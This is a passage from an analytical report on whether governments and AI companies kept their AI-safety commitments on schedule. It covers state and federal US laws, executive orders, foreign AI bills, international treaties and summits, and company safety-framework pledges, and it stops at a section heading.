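Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, took effect on 1 August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged this law too, five days before it took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling left the free-speech question open and xAI has appealed, but the law stayed in force while the dispute continued.

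Minnesota's attorney general opposed xAI's request, while Colorado's agreed to a pause. A lawsuit alone therefore did not determine whether a law took effect on time.

Connecticut's AI act began to impose duties on 1 October 2026, Mills reports, including a requirement that employers disclose whether AI was involved when they give notice of mass layoffs. An Illinois law on AI in employment has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. California's legislature delayed the start of the state's AI Transparency Act by seven months, from 1 January to 2 August 2026. That act requires large providers of generative AI to offer tools for detecting AI-made content.

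### California's and New York's laws on frontier developers

Most of these laws concern decisions about individuals or misuse of images. California and New York have also passed laws that aim to prevent catastrophes by regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors each year from 2026. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

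A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and to protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. It still covers only the largest models, despite Newsom's earlier objection, so it was weakened mainly in what it requires of developers. It took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

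New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the text closer to California's law, removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start date from March 2026 (90 days after signing) to January 2027.

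| Law | Outcome | Start date | What went |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Lapsed by veto | None | The whole bill |
| California SB 53 | Kept | 1 January 2026, on time | Nothing after signature |
| New York RAISE Act | Delayed and diluted | 1 January 2027, about nine months late | The release ban and 90% of the maximum fines |

SB 53 counts as a kept commitment because the state carried out the signed law on the promised date. Anyone who planned around SB 1047's audits would still have nothing to rely on. A legislature's vote is weak evidence of what will finally bind companies when the governor can veto a bill or bargain over its text.

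Under California's SB 53, a company that departs from its published framework can be breaking the law. Before SB 53, such frameworks were voluntary policies. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. An outside group's accusation is not enforcement, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, up to $1 million per violation.

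Some of the law's effects are also hard for outsiders to see. Developers report incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose yearly anonymised summaries do not begin until 2027. New York cannot enforce its act until January at the earliest.

### Biden's 2023 order

Executive orders can set very short deadlines because the president directs the agencies that do the work. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Stanford University researchers built a public tracker for the order and identified 150 requirements in it. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year on schedule.

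That figure came from the administration. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring specialists that were due by the end of March 2024. It found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. This supports the White House's account, but the 13 requirements are only about 9% of those in Stanford's count, and hiring plans are easier to deliver than new regulations.

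Many of the deadlines also required only that an agency send the president a report or a draft. For example, the order gave officials 270 days to submit a proposed national security memorandum on AI. Biden signed the final version about three months after that deadline, but officials could still have met it by submitting their proposal on time.

Whether a document counts as late can depend on which deadline is used. The White House budget office issued rules on federal agencies' use of AI on 28 March 2024, exactly on the executive order's 150-day deadline. But a 2020 law had already required such guidance by September 2021, so under that law the rules were about 30 months late.

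Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of the work agencies had finished under it stayed in place. Guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remained available, and a pilot programme continued to give researchers access to computing power. The AI Safety Institute, set up by the Commerce Department inside NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Trump's budget office replaced the rules on agencies' use of AI but kept chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and extra checks on high-impact systems.

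The order's continuing duties did not last as well. It had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this reporting regular, but never finalised it. A safety plan that relied on those reports in 2025 would have failed, even though agencies had met their deadlines in 2024.

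### Trump's orders by the same test

Trump's orders also set deadlines. The table compares selected tasks from both presidents, using the date each result became public. Tasks that required only a submission to the president may have been completed earlier.

| Order | Task | Due | Public result | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, October 2023 | Rules for agencies' use of AI | 28 Mar 2024 | 28 Mar 2024 | 0 |
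| Biden, October 2023 | NIST guidance on generative AI | 26 Jul 2024 | 26 Jul 2024 | 0 |
| Biden, October 2023 | Report on models that anyone can download | 26 Jul 2024 | 30 Jul 2024 | 4 |
| Trump, January 2025 | New rules for agencies' use of AI | 24 Mar 2025 | 3 Apr 2025 | 10 |
| Trump, January 2025 | National AI action plan | 22 Jul 2025 | 23 Jul 2025 | 1 |
| Trump, April 2025 | Guidance on school grants for AI | 22 Jul 2025 | 22 Jul 2025 | 0 |
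| Trump, July 2025 | Guidance on ideological bias in AI that agencies buy | 20 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 21 |
| Trump, December 2025 | Task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 Jan 2026 | 9 Jan 2026 | 0 |
| Trump, December 2025 | List of burdensome state AI laws | 11 Mar 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Two of the three Biden tasks and two of the five Trump tasks with known dates were public by the deadline. Every late result came out within about three weeks of the deadline. These are prominent tasks rather than a random sample, and there are too few to show that either administration was more punctual.

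The review of public records could verify fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements from two orders of Trump's first term and the 2020 statute. But the Government Accountability Office could question the agencies directly, so the gap between 40% and 100% does not measure a difference between the two presidents.

In these cases, agencies usually delivered documents within weeks of the deadline when the White House was pressing for them. Planners can infer little from this punctuality about how long a policy will last or whether it will work. Trump's task force, for example, was ready a day early, but it cannot overturn a state law by itself.

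### The federal effort to override state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. An executive order cannot do this alone. In his December 2025 order, Trump therefore directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, sought to use federal funding to pressure states, and asked for a legislative proposal. The White House published that proposal, a legislative framework, in March 2026, but Congress has not enacted it.

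Such pressure can work without a court victory, as in Colorado, which repealed its act before any judge had ruled on whether it was constitutional. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's repealed rules on algorithmic discrimination.

Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on preempting state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them. In July, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill later that year and failed.

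In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower version, a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). That would protect them from being revoked by a later president, as Biden's order was. But a safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

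Federal preemption could weaken a safety plan by displacing even state laws that started on time. If Congress replaced California's SB 53 with a weaker federal rule, companies would lose duties they already have. A strong federal rule could instead extend such duties to states that have none, so the effect of a preemption bill depends on its terms.

### Bills and laws after the November 2026 elections

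By September 2026, members of both houses of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Willingness to regulate had grown, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected progress to be slow.

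There are far fewer laws. The clearest example of a federal AI law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave online platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has passed no general standard for AI safety.

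Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump remains president, so a new law needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

Bills expire if the current Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters then have to reintroduce them. Most of those bills should not count as broken commitments, because a bill shows only that one or more legislators want something. Counting every expired bill as slippage would make the government look far less reliable than it is, and counting every new bill as progress would overstate its reliability.

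## How have AI laws and agreements fared in other countries and between governments?

In many countries the government introduces most important bills, so a bill that never appears can be a broken government promise. These promises rarely have dates as exact as those in the EU's AI Act, and agreements between governments often have no date. Judging whether they were kept requires checking what ministers originally said they would do, and by when.

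### The UK's missing AI bill

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, the government used weaker wording in the July 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch announces planned laws. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). A government could keep that promise by trying and failing to pass a law, so the manifesto is the better text to score.

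The UK's planned AI bill would have required companies to submit large language models for testing by the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The bill was expected before Christmas 2024, but by February 2025 Labour sources said it would come in summer 2025 at the earliest, and ministers had become reluctant to discourage American investment. A briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), also linked the delay to relations with Washington.

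The UK government had not introduced an AI bill by the end of summer 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords who has proposed his own AI bill, complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that a consultation announced in late autumn had not appeared by spring 2026. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not mention an AI bill.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Burnham's government had two months to reply. It responded on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the role of existing regulators.

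The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but no law forbids the training itself. Copyright law also gives the government no right to test a model trained abroad.

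Two years after the bill was first expected, the government still could not compel the tests that the bill was supposed to require. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. One is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The UK also lacks mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity.

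Burnham set out a new position on 30 November. In the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the record of a hearing before the chairs of Commons committees, the prime minister read from a letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham proposed four principles, which appear in full in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026):

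- people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong
- developers must disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks
- AI should be developed for good, with the most capable models kept from bad actors.

British prime minister Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its November 2027 summit. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which the government has set no timetable. But he accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

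The manifesto gave no year, so the government can still keep its pledge before the next general election, due by August 2029, but the expected date for the bill has slipped. If ministers wait for the G20 summit, the bill will appear almost three years late at best, and Parliament will have less than two years to pass it. Waiting would also make a domestic law depend on the agreement of other countries.

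The promise on deepfakes fared better. Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, and the offence took effect in February 2026. As in the EU and Minnesota, a narrow rule against sexual images passed while broader AI rules were delayed or in dispute.

### Canada's abandoned act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and created a commissioner to help enforce the rules. In March 2023 the government said the act would take effect no earlier than 2025.

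Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics objected that legislators could not tell what they were being asked to approve. The minister responsible proposed extensive amendments in late 2023. A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, which killed all unfinished government bills. After two and a half years, the act had not reached a final vote in either house.

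The act lapsed, and Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, decided against reintroducing it as it stood. The government has been replacing it with separate measures. In June 2026 it published an AI strategy and introduced a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would give companies that run AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly.

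*AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who said the bill's effect would depend heavily on details still to be worked out. The old act had the same weakness. Solomon has since promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026). Like Colorado's replacement act, the bill and the promised regulator count as new commitments. A duty on chatbot companies would do little for someone whom screening software rejected for a job, one of the cases the old act was meant to address.

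### Brazil's two bills

Brazil's lower house passed a short AI bill in September 2021. The Senate thought it too weak and asked a commission of legal experts for a new text, which was introduced as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The new bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does, and gives people rights to an explanation and a human review. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 after removing social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

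The bill then went to the Chamber, where supporters hoped for a vote by the end of 2025. That vote did not take place, and the October 2026 general election left less time for one in 2026. Each house has passed a different AI bill, more than three years apart. The Senate diluted its bill, which was then delayed in the Chamber, although no law set a deadline for passing it. The status of the Senate's bill after early 2026 is unclear.

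### South Korea and Japan started on time

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of high-impact AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and take extra safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Some foreign companies must also appoint a local representative.

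The law allows fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Before the start date, the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so no company should face a fine before January 2027. During that time, the ministry planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of people's rights.

The EU's law itself set a one-year gap before fines on general-purpose models, but in South Korea the ministry added the gap after the law had passed. South Korea's act took effect on time, but with an announced period of non-enforcement. A $20,000 fine would hardly matter to a large AI company. The limit on investigations matters more because it reduces what the government can learn about compliance.

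심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services regards South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a useful example for other countries. AWS sells cloud computing and AI, so it has an obvious interest in favoring rules that make fines less likely.

The first amendments also added little pressure. They took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), a review of the act's first six months in the Korean newspaper Edaily. Public bodies must now give AI products and services priority consideration, and people who have difficulty using AI can get support. Businesses still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact. The EU's guidelines on the same question were probably late.

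Japan's cabinet approved a less ambitious AI bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May, although the governing coalition had no majority in the lower house. The law was fully in force by 1 September, within its three-month deadline. In December, the cabinet adopted the national AI plan that the law required.

The law mainly promotes AI. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but there are no fines. In early 2024, ruling-party legislators had suggested a stricter law with penalties for developers of the most powerful models. The government dropped that idea before it introduced the bill, and it fully kept the commitment it did make.

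Modest aims probably helped Japan's law start on time. It could take effect without technical standards, inspectors or assessment bodies, and companies had little reason to fight it. But South Korea's law imposes more demanding duties and also started on time, so a law does not have to be as light as Japan's to meet its start date.

### China's general law and its narrower rules

In June 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a general AI law in its yearly plan among the drafts to be prepared for the national legislature. The law was also in the 2024 plan, but not in the 2025 one. In November 2026 the government again promised to speed up AI legislation, without giving a date for a general law. More than three years after the first plan, no official draft had been published. This is a delay, though listing the law as a draft to prepare was not a promise that it would pass.

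China has regulated particular uses of AI through administrative rules. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issues these with other ministries and does not need a legislative vote. The table gives the time from the public draft to the day the rules took effect.

| Subject of the rules | Public draft | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 Aug 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 6 |
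| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 28 Jan 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI services for the public | 11 Apr 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 4 |
| Facial recognition | 8 Aug 2023 | 1 Jun 2025 | 22 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 14 Sep 2024 | 1 Sep 2025 | 12 |

The median for the Chinese rules is 11 months. The EU's AI Act took more than 45 months from the Commission's proposal to the first bans, although it covers far more than any of the Chinese rules. The Chinese figures also leave out any drafts that officials never finished, so they measure how long completed rules took, not how likely a draft is to be completed.

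The drafts did not commit the regulator to a start date, so we can tell how quickly it acted but not whether it acted on time. It acted quickly but still weakened its rules on generative AI. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating prohibited output, and it set specific fines. The final version removed both provisions and exempted systems not offered to the public.

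The rules have practical effects. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the regulator's required registration. But much of that process concerns political content, so planners interested in catastrophic risks cannot assume that a registered model has passed tests for those risks.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. The UK, the US, the EU and seven other parties signed on the first day, and others, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, signed in 2025.

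By signing the convention, a government shows that it intends to join, but a country is bound only once it ratifies. The convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. By autumn 2025, at least 14 parties had signed and none had ratified. It is unclear how many have ratified since then, but the UK had not done so by mid-November 2026. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in international AI rules of this kind.

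No date was set for the AI convention to take effect, so it is not formally late. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which also required five ratifications, took effect 31 months after opening for signature. By December 2026, the AI convention had been open for 27 months.

The treaty became weaker during negotiations. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to address the risks they pose through "other appropriate measures". Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Even if ratified, the treaty might therefore add few duties for the companies that build the most capable models.

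### What the AI summits delivered

The UK held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The participants kept most of the practical promises they made there. South Korea was to co-host a second summit within six months and did so in Seoul in May 2024, about three weeks late. France was to host the next one a year after Bletchley and held it in Paris in February 2025, three months late. An international panel of scientists delivered an interim report on AI safety in time for the Seoul summit and the full report before the Paris one.

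Governments did less well on a promise with more bearing on AI companies. At Seoul, where companies also made pledges, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, so they missed at least that date. A network of government AI safety institutes, also agreed at Seoul, first met in November 2024.

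The UK and the US then refused to sign the Paris declaration, while 66 other nations signed, by City AM's count. The refusals broke no promise, but they do not bode well for later agreements. The Manchester Compact will need US support, and a country that would not sign a non-binding statement in 2025 may not accept independent checks on its leading companies in 2027. Burnham may find it easier to win support than Starmer did, since the AI incidents of 2026 have changed opinions in several governments.

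Governments were good at holding meetings and publishing reports close to the promised date, as with the American executive orders. They found it much harder to agree on limits to what companies may build. The meetings and reports still had value, and the UK institute's warning to Burnham shows that a body created in 2023 could still influence policy three years later.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

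In November 2013, the members of a UN treaty on inhumane weapons agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The talks work by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. By 2019 they had produced 11 guiding principles but no rules.

In 2023 the governments told their experts to set out the elements of a possible agreement, preferably by the end of 2025, and to report to a conference in 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and called for a binding treaty by 2026. He could not commit the governments to that date, so they did not break a promise by missing it.

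At the conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting international rules and gave the experts two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. Even if the experts finish on time, governments will still have to adopt the text and then ratify any treaty. Planners who need binding limits on such weapons before 2029 should not count on these talks.

### Late, never passed or without penalties

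Of the six countries, South Korea and Japan brought general AI laws into force on schedule. The other four have no such law, or had none when last reported. Six countries are too few to calculate a rate, but they suggest that outside the EU and the US, the main risk is that a law is delayed or abandoned before it passes. In the table, "late" covers measures that missed a target but that governments still say they will deliver.

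| Group | Measure | First promise | Promised date | Present state | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | UK AI bill | Manifesto, June 2024 | Bill expected by end of 2024 | No bill or timetable | Delay |
| Late | China's general AI law | Cabinet plan, June 2023 | Draft planned for 2023 | Promised again in November 2026 | Delay |
| Late | UN rules on autonomous weapons | Mandate, 2023 | Elements preferably by end of 2025 | Two years of drafting to begin | Delay |
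| Never passed | Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill, June 2022 | 2025 at the earliest | Died in January 2025 | Lapse |
| Never passed | Brazil's Bill 2338 | Bill, May 2023 | None in law | Senate only by early 2026; now unclear | Dilution and delay |
| Never agreed | Risk thresholds from the Seoul summit | May 2024 | February 2025 | Not in the Paris declaration | Lapse |
| Awaiting ratification | Council of Europe convention | Adopted May 2024 | None | At least 14 signatures; ratifications unclear | Dilution before adoption |
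| In force without penalties | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | On time; no fines until at least January 2027 | Temporary non-enforcement |
| In force without penalties | Japan's AI law | Bill, February 2025 | Within three months of publication | On time; contains no fines | None |
| In force with penalties | China's five narrower rules | Drafts, 2021 to 2024 | Set in the final rules | All in force | Dilution in at least one |

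## Do AI companies do what they have promised governments?

AI companies have made two main sets of safety promises to governments. In 2023 the White House secured pledges on testing, security and public reporting. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for testing their most capable models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Neither set included penalties or inspections, so most of the evidence on whether companies kept their promises comes from researchers and campaigners who compared the promises with public documents.

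### The White House pledges of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight pledges included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-made sound and images, and reporting publicly on what models can do. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

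Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on their pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

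The average score is 53% in one version of the study and 52% in another. The listed company scores add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with less than 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

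The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

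Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. The body of the study also gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit only 17%.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, so a company that had done the work without disclosing it scored the same as one that had done nothing. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly. The researchers thought this scoring rule was fair because the companies had made their pledges in public and could raise their scores by publishing more.

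This matters most for model weights, because a company has good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence about how well companies protected their models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so the other companies could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

Some scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than the 53% average.

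A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, either. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to advertise them.

### Evidence since 2024

The scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, and at least one score is now out of date. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, scored for sharing information with the government. In May 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Google and Microsoft had signed the White House pledges but xAI had not, so by the same test the score would rise from two of 16 companies to at least four.

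Companies also share more with one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

Outsiders still know little about how AI companies protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, does not assess how much they spend on this protection because companies rarely disclose it.

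### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The Seoul pledge is easier to score because it required companies to publish a document by a deadline. Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each agreed to publish a framework that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the pledge's strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds. The law firm Freshfields notes that companies were to release the details before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

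By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR listed the same 12 companies in December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI | 11 |
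| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | xAI | 1 |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Most of the 11 met the deadline, several in the last days before the summit, but it is unclear whether Nvidia did. xAI published its draft as the summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

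The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The press release, reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), lists Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that missed at least part of the pledge. METR's list of publishers includes ten of the original 16, the same number that the Midas Project credited with full or partial compliance.

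The signatories that had published nothing by March 2025 still had published nothing nine months later. In most of the EU's cases, a missed date led to a later one, but the companies that missed this deadline faced no new date and little pressure to publish at all.

The count for 2026 is less complete. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework in June 2026. It is unclear whether the other six have published one since METR's December list. So between 12 and 18 of the 20 signatories (60% to 90%) had a framework by mid-2026, and the number is probably nearer the lower end because little changed in 2025.

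The missing companies include at least one significant developer, Mistral. It launched its most capable model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, and says the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skills.

### Publishing a framework is not the same as following it

Some published frameworks omit elements that the companies promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records whether each framework sets capability thresholds and conditions for halting a model's deployment or development. The share of signatories that can be counted as having kept the Seoul pledge falls quickly as the test gets stricter.

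| Test | Companies that pass, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework or a related document | 14 | 70% |
| Published a safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| It has thresholds and conditions for halting either deployment or development | 9 | 45% |
| It has thresholds and conditions for halting both | 6 | 30% |

METR's categories do not exactly match the pledge's wording, so the last two rows are approximate. The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026, four of them had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's index.

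It is harder to establish whether a company follows its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. It found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised.

The index offers some evidence, much of it from the companies themselves. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked each company whether its framework was unpublished, published but still being implemented, or published and substantially implemented. The 2026 edition of the index, two years after Seoul, rates Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. Anthropic's rating comes from its own survey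 answer, which the institute could not verify. xAI did not return the 2026 survey.

The index's grades warrant more caution than these basic facts. Seven outside reviewers read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. They graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the six area grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

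The index that gave Anthropic a C+ also grades companies on matters they never promised governments anything about, such as how well they protect whistleblowers. A company can therefore keep every pledge and still get a poor grade, so the C+ does not measure what share of its promises Anthropic kept.

The institute also campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave a dire warning about AI at a UN conference. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose business customers can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to a low grade, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in 2024.

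### Late documents and late access

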